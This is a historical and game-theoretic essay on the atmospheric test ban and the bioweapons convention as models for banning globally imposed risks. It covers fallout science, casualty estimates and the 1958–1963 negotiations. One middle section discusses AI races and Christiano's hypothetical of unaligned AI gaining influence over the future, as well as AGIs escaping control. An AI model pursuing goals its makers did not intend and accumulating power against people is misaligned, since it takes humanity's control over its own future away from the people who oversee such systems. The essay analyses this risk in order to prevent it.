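# The atmospheric nuclear test ban and the bioweapons ban as precedents for banning risks imposed on everyone

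## Risks that one country imposes on all others, and why the reckless can gain from them

Two Cold War treaties banned activities that endangered people far beyond the countries carrying them out. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide to the treaty, it also forbids explosions anywhere else if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. Underground tests otherwise stayed legal. The treaty took effect that October, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 125 parties by 2017.

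The Biological Weapons Convention, negotiated at a disarmament conference in Geneva, followed nine years later. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological or toxin weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The Convention had 187 member states by late 2025, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*.

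Atmospheric nuclear testing and bioweapons both created a globally imposed risk, which is a danger that one actor creates for people everywhere, most of whom had no say in it. An actor may create such a risk because most of the harm would fall on others, or because it cares little about the harm, even to itself. People often conflate these two problems, but a ban has to work differently for each.

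### Everyone gains from a ban, and everyone would like an exemption

Suppose one of 100 equal countries takes up an activity that brings it 10 units of benefit but does 1 unit of harm to every country, itself included. That country gains 9 units overall. The other 99 lose 1 each, so the world as a whole loses 90. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the decision an externality.

If all 100 countries do it, each gains 10 from its own activity and loses 1 from each of the 100 activities, which leaves it 90 worse off than if none did. So every country gains from a ban that binds everyone. But each would also like to be the only one exempt, because it would then gain 9 instead of nothing. The temptation is the same whatever the others do, because taking up the activity always adds 10 and subtracts 1.

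The economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) gives this situation a general form. A country that carries on receives *bz*, where *z* is the number of countries that abstain, and a country that abstains receives −*c* + *dz*. Here *c* is what a country gives up by abstaining, while *b* and *d* are the benefits that each abstention brings to a country that carries on and to one that abstains. Barrett requires *c* > *d* ≥ *b* > 0. The example of the hundred countries has *c* = 10 and *b* = *d* = 1, if the outcome in which nobody abstains counts as zero. If a country gained only half a unit from the activity, *c* would be less than *d* and there would be no dilemma. Every country would give up the activity anyway, and a treaty would only record that. Sceptics about arms control suspect that many successful bans are of this kind.

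Where the dilemma is real, states may refuse to join a ban, and no world government can make them. Suppose 99 countries keep the ban while one, the holdout, stays out and keeps doing what the ban forbids. The 99 can threaten to resume the activity themselves. But carrying out the threat would raise each one's loss from 1 to 90, and the holdout can work that out too.

With these numbers, the threat to resume is believable only in a small group. When eleven countries abstain, each gives up a benefit of 10 and avoids harm of 11. If one leaves, the other ten each give up 10 to avoid 10, so they lose nothing by resuming, and if they do, the deserter is worse off than before it left. With twelve members the threat fails, because the eleven who remain still do better by abstaining than by punishing the deserter. Similarly, Barrett's general result is that a self-enforcing treaty can hold about 200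 countries to full cooperation only when the total gains from cooperating are "small". In the theory, the main difficulty is getting countries to join and stay, and once that is solved, compliance poses little further difficulty.

Barrett assumes that countries are equal and admits that real ones are not. The assumption matters because only a few states could test nuclear weapons in 1963. Suppose only four of the hundred countries are capable of the activity. Under a pact among those four, each would give up a benefit of 10 to avoid harm of 4. They would reject it, even though it would spare the world harm of 400 for a total sacrifice of 40. Having few actors makes bargaining simpler, but it also means that nearly all the harm falls on countries with nothing to trade. It is therefore puzzling that the testing states agreed to a ban.

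Barrett later sorted such problems by what it takes to solve them. His table, reprinted by AI Impacts (2016), lists bans on nuclear testing and on biotechnology research as "mutual restraint", which costs little to finance but is hard to enforce. Mutual restraint can fail if a single country refuses to take part, unlike defence against asteroids, which one willing country can supply for everybody.

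### The actor that ignores the catastrophe

A strategy might instead bring its owner a guaranteed gain of 10 and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that means a loss of 5,000 for every actor, including the one responsible. A cautious actor declines because its own expected loss of 50 outweighs the gain, so it needs neither a treaty nor concern for others to refuse. A reckless actor, one that gives little or no weight to a catastrophe that would also strike itself, accepts for the sake of the 10. As long as nothing goes wrong, it pulls ahead of its cautious rivals, and this lead is the recklessness advantage.

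An actor that cares somewhat about its own loss, but counts less than a fifth of it, will still accept this gamble. An actor that cares as much as anyone will also accept it if it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, since it then expects to lose only 5. This second actor is mistaken rather than reckless, or perhaps it is right and the others are mistaken, but from outside it looks the same as the first.

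Repetition makes the position worse. After ten rounds, the reckless actor is 100 ahead, and there is a nearly 10 percent chance that the catastrophe has happened. After 69 rounds, that chance is 50 percent.

The ordinary polluter in the first example would sign a ban if it could be sure that all the others were bound as well, because their restraint is worth 99 to it. The purely reckless actor has no such reason to sign, because its cautious rivals already decline the gamble. A ban would take away its advantage and give it nothing it values in return. Promises of mutual restraint, on which arms control usually relies, therefore do little to restrain it. Someone has to impose a penalty that it cares about or physically prevent the activity.

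Cautious actors may not stay cautious once a rival is ahead. If coming second is in itself a loss of more than 40, even an actor that weighs the catastrophe in full will take the gamble. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this pressure on governments, where officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence from a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Taste for risk alone did not explain the choices. Volunteers playing a game are in a very different position from ministers deciding policy, but the effect is in the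 direction expected from the arithmetic.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) quantifies the two pressures in an economic model. Three AI laboratories choose how fast to develop, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. None is reckless in the sense used here, since each counts its own loss, but each ignores the danger it imposes on the other two and wants the commercial prize for arriving first. When they race, they pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4.1 percent. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than nine tenths of that gap if it is done before making the laboratories count the danger to each other, and less if it is done after. Gan took the 75 percent from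 a scenario and did not estimate it. If the figure is 25 percent instead, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap. A more useful result for the study of bans is that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry becomes much less safe than it would be if the same rule bound everyone.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the common view that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing sacrifices safety, that people overrate the prize, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If this is right, the loss from coming second is less than the 40 in the example, and a clear-headed actor should not race even if its rival does. Only reckless or mistaken actors would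 then race. The disagreement depends on how much an actor loses by coming second and how large the danger is, and nobody has measured either.

### Copying the reckless or stopping them

In September 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up a version of the question of how much cautious people should worry about rivals who will do things they won't. His idea is named after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory, which applies to symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt. In these games the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any move and then "steal" the winning strategy by using it too.

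In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and that "unaligned" AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, controls the remaining 1 percent. Ideally, humans would end up with at least 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future. Jessica Taylor had argued that they should. Imagine splitting the humans into 99 groups, each matching the AI in resources and skill. Since the AI has no edge over any single group, no group should expect to finish behind it. The argument assumes that for any strategy open to the AI, a human group of similar size has an equivalent one that gains it similar influence. For example, if the unaligned AI makes money, an aligned AI can make money in the same way and pay it into a different account. A minority can't always copy the majority in return, because some strategies rely on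 having many like-minded allies.

Christiano thought recklessness was one way the assumption could fail. A cautious group can see what a reckless group is doing and still be unable to copy it, because the same move carries a penalty of 50 for the cautious group. He considered this a minor problem, which is reasonable within his setup. Most ways of gaining influence, such as earning money or finding partners, carry no risk of catastrophe and can be copied, and the reckless group starts with a hundredth of the resources. His view is harder to defend if the most productive strategies are also the dangerous ones. Christiano thought that present decisions shape the long run mostly by shifting influence between groups "(or by causing extinction)", and the possibility of extinction does not depend on how small the reckless group is.

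He also remarked that a majority does not have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority instead. This remark matters more for the history of treaties, since a ban is meant to let the majority do that.

In the comments under the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that the "assumption" was actually a goal to work towards. If the goal proved out of reach, Dai wrote, it would make more sense to prevent unaligned AI from arising at all, for instance by coordinating the world's governments. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name. Prevention is then the fallback if copying fails, but it is also difficult. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that global coordination would be enough, partly because attack may be much easier than defence.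 To stop a dangerous project, the majority must also learn of it before it succeeds.

In Christiano's example, the reckless hold 1 percent of the resources, so the majority has far more than they do. But the states that tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere included the two strongest on earth, and no coalition of the others could have stopped them by force.

### Steady harm and the chance of disaster

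The worked examples also differ in how often the harm occurs. In the first, every country loses 1 every time, while in the second, no country loses anything until they all lose 5,000 at once. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts from a nuclear explosion and settles, sometimes across the whole globe, was the first kind of harm. It came down after every open-air test and scientists could measure it, although whether it made any particular person ill was a matter of chance. An escaped pathogen or an AI catastrophe is the second kind.

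The preambles of the two treaties reflect the difference. The parties to the test ban wished to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", which was already happening (quoted from the National Archives' *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space*). The parties to the Convention, in the text from the National Academies Press, refer to the possible use of disease as a weapon and hold that "no effort should be spared to minimize this risk".

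Standard risk analysis compares steady harms with unlikely catastrophes by multiplying the size of each loss by its probability. The physicist Adrian Kent applied this method to a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which some people feared might create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. The theoretical case against this was strong, but physicists had also tried to reassure people with an upper bound on the probability of 2 in 100 million over ten years. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2002) pointed out that, with six billion people alive, this bound still allows for 120 expected deaths, though the true risk could well have been zero. He then estimated that matching the existing rules on radiation, a steady harm, would require a limit of about one in a thousand trillion per year, even on tolerant assumptions and with no value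 placed on future generations.

People who have made such decisions have not come near that figure. Before the first atomic test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have called off the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. By Kent's method, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to 18,000 expected deaths in a world of six billion. Kent could find no calculation to support the three-in-a-million figure. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

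When a harm is steady, sampling can settle this kind of argument. When the harm is a chance of disaster, the evidence arrives too late, and until then each safe outcome seems to support those who took the risk. Fikri Pitsuwan, in a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, models generations that decide in turn whether to try a risky technology. Each one that tries it and survives encourages the next to try again. A generation that foresees this may hold back, even more than it should, but a reckless actor has no reason to. A reckless actor that takes the 1 percent gamble thirty times has about a three in four chance of avoiding disaster. If it does, it is 300 ahead, and its record looks exactly like that of an actor that judged the danger correctly.

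## How fallout from nuclear tests became a worldwide concern, 1954 to 1963

Between 1945 and 1980, five countries set off 543 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, including the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Their combined yield was 440 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). These figures come from *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The 25 largest explosions released nearly two thirds of the total, so a few very big bombs account for most of the world's fallout.

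### How debris from a test reaches people elsewhere

Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, which splits heavy atoms, or from a combination of fission and fusion, which joins light ones. Fission leaves radioactive fragments, including strontium-90, cesium-137 and iodine-131. When a bomb explodes on the ground, about half of its strontium-90 comes down near the site or within a few thousand kilometres downwind. The other half travels much farther, and so does all the debris from a bomb that explodes high in the air.

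Debris from a small bomb mostly stays in the lower atmosphere, where rain soon washes it out. The cloud from a megaton-sized bomb rises into the stratosphere, above the weather. According to UNSCEAR, particles stay in the lower stratosphere for an average of 3 to 12 months in the polar regions and 8 to 24 months nearer the equator, and they leave fastest in spring. Winds carry them around the globe before they fall. About 90 percent of the strontium-90 that settled worldwide came down from the stratosphere.

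Strontium-90 is dangerous because it behaves chemically like calcium. Plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants and pass it into their milk, and people who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. Half of it decays in about 29 years, so it stays radioactive in bones and teeth for decades.

Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so most of what enters the stratosphere decays before it falls. It mainly harms people downwind of a test, who consume it in fresh milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland. One study estimated thyroid doses for 3,545 people who had lived near the American test site in Nevada. Five had estimated doses more than thirty times the average, and all five had drunk milk from a family-owned goat.

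Carbon-14 forms outside the bomb, when neutrons from the explosion strike nitrogen in the air. It becomes part of carbon dioxide, which plants absorb, and eventually reaches every living thing. The yearly dose is tiny, but carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years. Fusion releases neutrons too, so a bomb with almost no fission would still produce carbon-14.

Scientists express the combined effect of these substances on the body in sieverts. A dose of about 6 sieverts is usually fatal. UNSCEAR estimates that the average annual dose from fallout worldwide peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert). It had dropped below 0.006 millisieverts by the 1990s.

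### Castle Bravo and the *Lucky Dragon*

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The bomb stood on a coral reef, and the explosion threw up huge amounts of radioactive coral.

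About five hours later, a powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll. Many inhabitants thought it was snow, and some played in it and ate it, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* recounts.

Brookings also reports traces of the debris in Australia, India, Japan, the United States and Europe. The US authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, but took two days to reach Rongelap. By UNSCEAR's figures, people there received an average of 1.9 sieverts of radiation from outside the body, about 17,000 times the worldwide average dose from fallout in 1963, the peak year.

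The test became public when a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, returned to port on 14 March with 23 sick and contaminated men. It had been fishing 14 miles outside the American danger area. The US Navy had drawn that boundary to keep foreign observers away, without regard to health. The crew's external doses ranged from 1.7 to 6 sieverts. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September of liver ailments that the radiation may have aggravated. The US government sent his widow a cheque worth $2,800 and later paid Japan $2 million for the losses from Bravo and other tests.

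American officials refused, on security grounds, to tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained. But Japan had no atomic secrecy rules, and information about the ash's composition reached the Japanese press. The US embassy asked whether the fishermen had Communist connections, and the Japanese Foreign Ministry found none.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end the tests in their area, or at least to secure precautions and compensation. Japan's foreign minister asked Washington to move its testing grounds as far away as possible or make the explosions smaller. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any moratorium because they believed the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union could catch up by cheating.

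The Marshallese and Japanese requests treated fallout largely as a problem of where the tests took place. Once people understood that debris from the stratosphere came down everywhere, moving tests to a more remote site no longer seemed an adequate answer. In May 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop testing, arguing that each test added to the radioactivity "over every part of the world". Pauling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Science and Peace* (1963), that more than 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks. He took a worldwide version to the United Nations in January 1958, and it eventually gathered 11,021 signatures from 49 countries. According to the National Library of Medicine, President Eisenhower complained about scientists who seemed "out of their own field of competence".

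### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

By the late 1950s the US government was finding more strontium-90 in soil and food each year. About half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk, and the rest from other foods, such as wheat. These measurements did not show how much ended up in children's bodies.

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in *Nature* that scientists collect children's milk teeth and measure the strontium-90 in them. A tooth takes up strontium while it forms and keeps it, so a tooth shed at seven records the child's earliest exposure. Scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, took up the idea that December. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey* reports that volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and that a federal grant of $197,454 paid for a laboratory at Washington University. In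 one month in the spring of 1960, volunteers collected 10,000 teeth. The total eventually reached 320,000, according to the UNC School of Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

The average child born in St. Louis in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. People often cite this result in accounts of the test ban, but it must have come after the ban, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The results that the physician Eric Reiss presented to the US Senate in support of the treaty must have come from older children's teeth. The tooth survey also measured only exposure. It did not track whether children with more strontium-90 became ill more often, and a fiftyfold increase from a very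 low level may still leave a small dose.

### A negligible risk and a large number of deaths

Scientists knew that large doses of radiation caused cancer and that radiation caused mutations in animals, but they disagreed about how much illness the low doses from fallout caused. Some thought the harm was proportional to the dose, however small, while others thought there was no harm below some threshold. They could not settle the question with statistics, because any extra cases would be too few to detect among the many cancers and birth defects with other causes.

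The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, defended testing. In a magazine article of February 1958, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), he equated the danger of worldwide fallout with that of "being one ounce overweight". Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American tests, also compared the dose from fallout with the larger dose from a luminous wristwatch. Later that month Teller debated Pauling on television in San Francisco. Pauling said continued testing would cause disease-producing mutations in 15,000 children a year. Teller replied that nobody had proved any damage, and that small doses might do none or even be helpful, according to *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology. He spent more of his time on the Soviet Union, because he thought a halt to testing endangered freedom far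 more than fallout endangered health.

Both sides could reach these conclusions from the same dose figures. The average dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963. If each sievert adds between 5 and 20 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of cancer, a range the US National Academies gave in 2006, that year's fallout gave the average person a chance of between 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 45,000 of getting cancer from it. Most people would ignore such a risk, but across the 3.2 billion people exposed, it implies between about 18,000 and 70,000 cancers from a single year's dose.

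Neuman (1958) argued against Teller in *To Test or Not to Test* that even the optimistic calculations in Teller's own book with Albert Latter implied some 2,000 possible cases of cancer for every year of testing. A committee of the Federation of American Scientists had found little disagreement about the basic exposure figures, and considered both "negligible" and "alarming" oversimplifications.

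The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, a designer of hydrogen bombs, did the multiplication explicitly. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, had asked him for an article attacking American plans for a "clean" bomb with little fission, but Sakharov treated the question as more than propaganda.

In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) calculated that the carbon-14 from a one-megaton explosion would deliver a total of 0.00075 roentgens (an older unit of dose) per person over some 8,000 years, assuming a constant population of 30 billion. He also assumed that one roentgen would seriously harm 3 people in 10,000, through hereditary disease, cancer or other effects, which gave roughly 6,600 victims. Strontium and cesium raised the figure to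 about 10,000 per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons that he believed countries had already tested.

Sakharov also answered the argument that progress always causes some deaths, as cars do. Cars make life better, he wrote, and individual accidents result from carelessness for which a court can hold someone responsible. Fallout from every explosion had victims, including people in neutral countries and in generations not yet born, and nobody could prove which deaths it had caused.

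Pauling's totals were higher. In his Nobel lecture, he estimated that if humanity survived long enough for the carbon-14 to decay, the tests up to 1963 would cause gross defects in 1.6 million children and about 16 million embryonic, newborn and childhood deaths. He expected another 2 million people then living to die 5 to 15 years early. He warned that the true numbers might be off by a factor of five or more in either direction. He also assumed 600 megatons of tests, well above UNSCEAR's later total. His carbon-14 figures were close to those in *Biological hazard to man of carbon-14 from nuclear weapons*, by three AEC scientists (Totter, Zelle and Hollister, 1958). In 1962 the US government's Federal Radiation Council estimated that tests through 1961 would cause between 0 and 100,000 deaths from leukemia and bone cancer in the United States.

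Later research has changed the components of Sakharov's estimate more than the result. The physicist Frank von Hippel found in 1990 that Sakharov's total dose was about four times too high and his risk per unit of dose about six times too low. In *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, von Hippel (2022) estimated that carbon-14 from all atmospheric tests would cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious health effects, mostly cancers. Sakharov's rate, scaled up to 440 megatons, gives 3 million. About half of such cancers are fatal with present treatment, so the tests would cause roughly 0.7 to 2.6 million deaths over thousands of years.

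This range understates the uncertainty because it is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest levels. It also depends on guesses about population size and cancer treatment in the distant future, since 90 percent of the carbon-14 dose will arrive after 2050. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, has published an argument for leaving out doses that are insignificant for each individual, which would remove much of the total. Pauling's prediction of inherited defects has the weakest support, because researchers have not demonstrated such effects even among the children of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

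A narrower estimate covers only strontium, cesium and other fission products, whose radiation people have mostly already received. Applying the National Academies' range to von Hippel's figure for that dose gives 200,000 to 800,000 cancers, about half of them fatal. This estimate also assumes that harm is proportional to dose, and no survey of death records could confirm the total.

### Why fallout was hard for governments to dismiss

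Public alarm alone did not stop the tests. In 1961 and 1962, after a pause, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded 264 megatons, three fifths of the total for the era of atmospheric testing. But fallout gave opponents of testing a kind of evidence rarely available to people worried about other global dangers.

Strontium-90 and cesium-137 have almost no natural background, so a laboratory that found them in milk knew they came from nuclear fission, and in those years mainly from bombs. Carbon-14 accounts for most of the estimated long-term dose and would do the most harm in the long run, but it received much less public attention because it was harder to detect. The tests added only about 2 percent to the world's natural stock.

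The testing countries also contaminated themselves. Between 1953 and 1965 about five times as much strontium-90 fell on the northern hemisphere as on the southern, and it fell most heavily in the temperate latitudes where most Americans, Soviet citizens and Britons lived. It was easier for a government to ignore a petition from Rongelap than to ignore parents in St. Louis who had sent their children's teeth to a laboratory. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Americans that "the malformation of even one baby" should concern them all. Like Pauling, he was judging fallout by the number of people it would harm, whereas Teller had emphasized how small the risk was to each person.

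Scientists could often trace fallout to the test that produced it, although nobody could trace a particular cancer to a test. From 1952 an American network collected fallout on sheets of sticky film at more than a hundred stations in many countries. Some explosions released unusual substances, such as tungsten-185, that let researchers follow their debris through the atmosphere. UNSCEAR later used the yields of individual tests to separate each country's contribution. American tests were the main source of strontium-90 fallout in the northern hemisphere before 1958, and Soviet tests were the main source from 1959 to 1967. Because tests could be detected, a ban seemed enforceable. Kenneth Thimann, a Harvard biologist who signed Pauling's petition, thought testing was a good place to begin because any breach "could be readily observed", according to a student newspaper's report, *University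 professors sign petition seeking end* (1958).

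## How the Partial Test Ban Treaty was agreed

Thimann was right about tests in the open air, but countries could also test underground, where breaches were much harder to detect. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain argued over this problem for almost five years. Once they stopped trying to ban underground tests, they agreed on a treaty in ten days.

The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, in a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the proposals of those years as mainly propaganda. The Soviet government made a more serious offer on 31 March 1958, when it announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one.

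The offer to halt testing divided President Eisenhower's advisers, as McDonnell (2023) recounts in *Working with the Adversary*. The Pentagon thought a halt would hurt the United States militarily. The science adviser, James Killian, thought it would help because it would preserve the American lead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was more concerned about the country's reputation. He argued that nobody would press the Soviets to accept American proposals as long as the United States insisted on testing.

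### Detecting a test from another country

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to assess whether a ban could be policed. They studied four methods of detecting a test: sampling the air for debris, listening for the sound wave, picking up the electromagnetic pulse, and recording tremors in the ground. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) covers the conference and the later talks, using 65 declassified American documents.

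An explosion in the open air produces all of these signals, though often not a strong tremor. Its debris drifts across borders, where other countries can collect it and identify it as coming from a bomb. The sound wave arrives sooner than the debris. When the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost immediately, before data came in from any other instrument, and analysts put its yield at about 150 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

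If a bomb explodes deep underground, the rock traps the debris and muffles the other signals, so foreign instruments record only a tremor, which an earthquake could also cause. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves outward in some directions and inward in others. Seismologists can see this difference in large tremors, but in small ones background vibration hides the first movement from distant instruments.

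At the time, the only way to be sure that an underground test had taken place was to visit the site and look for traces. Alexander Akalovsky, an interpreter and adviser on the American delegation, told ADST, an association that records American diplomats' recollections, that if "a wiggle on the seismograph" looked suspicious, you would be entitled to send a team to the spot. Tests above ground needed no such visits because fallout would reveal them.

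The Geneva scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to 1 kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 22 August 1958, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the other two countries did the same. All three hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November, which Eisenhower chose to overlook. The moratorium consisted of "unilateral statements", as a senator reminded colleagues during the 1963 debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The three countries did not write or sign a joint text.

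Some of the last American tests before the deadline were underground explosions meant to check the seismic methods. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that, according to the new data, the Geneva network could identify underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not 5. Air Force analysts also believed that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had assumed. Dulles feared that the reversal would look like "a breach of faith". The Soviet delegates called it a diversion and insisted on keeping to the Geneva report.

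Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then described a way to cheat. If a bomb exploded in the middle of a huge cavern, the pressure would fall before it reached the walls, and the rock would shake much less. George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, told Eisenhower in July 1959 that a 100-kiloton test could in theory look like one of half a kiloton. Checking every Soviet tremor of that size would take about 1,715 inspections a year. The scheme's weakness was the size of the cavern, since a 10-kiloton test would need about a million cubic metres, or a sphere more than 120 metres across. Even so, Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

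The Soviets had been right to object to the earthquake figures. The Air Force had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes "by a significant factor", but its work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. McDonnell considers the new data arguably the most important reason the moratorium failed, which would mean that it failed partly because of this error.

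The two sides nevertheless came close to a deal in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed banning all tests except underground ones that produced tremors below magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted on condition that everyone also refrain from the smaller tests while scientists improved the instruments for detecting them. The leaders were to settle the two remaining issues, the number of inspections and the length of this pause, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

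President Kennedy took over the talks in 1961. In April his intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would do them too much political damage, but many officials still feared that they might. In June Kennedy met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna, where Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and would accept no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the main question was how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible".

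Khrushchev acted first, announcing new tests at the end of August 1961. On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused six days later. The United States resumed testing underground on 15 September. "What choice did we have?" Kennedy said of the decision. "They had spit in our eye three times." On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 50 megatons, and the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962.

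### Twenty inspections or three

From 1960 the dispute over underground tests was largely about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The table gives the positions that Burr and Montford trace through the documents.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Inspections required, number left open | None |
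| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with 5 as a private minimum | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Inspections preferred, no number raised | None |

The figure of 20 inspections a year came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the larger tremors that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, a single secret test would have a 20 percent chance of being inspected, and a series of five would have about a 67 percent chance of at least one inspection. With three inspections a year, those chances would fall to 3 percent and 14 percent.

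Spies and photographs could have directed inspectors to likely sites, but a visit might still have found nothing. Harold Brown, scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought inspections had a "very small" probability of success. American officials therefore saw them mainly as a deterrent, and Khrushchev had written in 1959 that the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". By 1962 a Pentagon research programme had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for tests than previously thought, so each inspection would cover a larger share of the doubtful cases. This helps explain why the West reduced the number of inspections it asked for.

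The Soviet figure came from Khrushchev's belief that inspectors would be spies, and had little to do with seismology. He later wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". He had grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. This was a case of the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. Safeguards against spying did not remove the problem, because Khrushchev wanted to hide how few missiles he had, and an inspector might learn something about that just by travelling.

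Kennedy was also constrained, because two thirds of the Senate had to approve any treaty. James Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the drafts, told ADST that most of his colleagues doubted the Senate would accept three inspections but thought five might be possible. They asked the Soviets what inspectors would be free to do on each visit, hoping better inspections would make up for fewer of them, but the Soviets would not discuss it.

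### From Cuba to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for two weeks the two countries were close to war. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year after all. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. When the Americans asked for eight to ten, Khrushchev felt that he had made a concession for nothing, and in March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

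Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev kept writing to each other in secret and agreed to hold talks in Moscow. Kennedy announced them on 10 June in a speech at American University. He called for an end to Cold War hostility and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. The Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech, according to the JFK Library, and Khrushchev later called it the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

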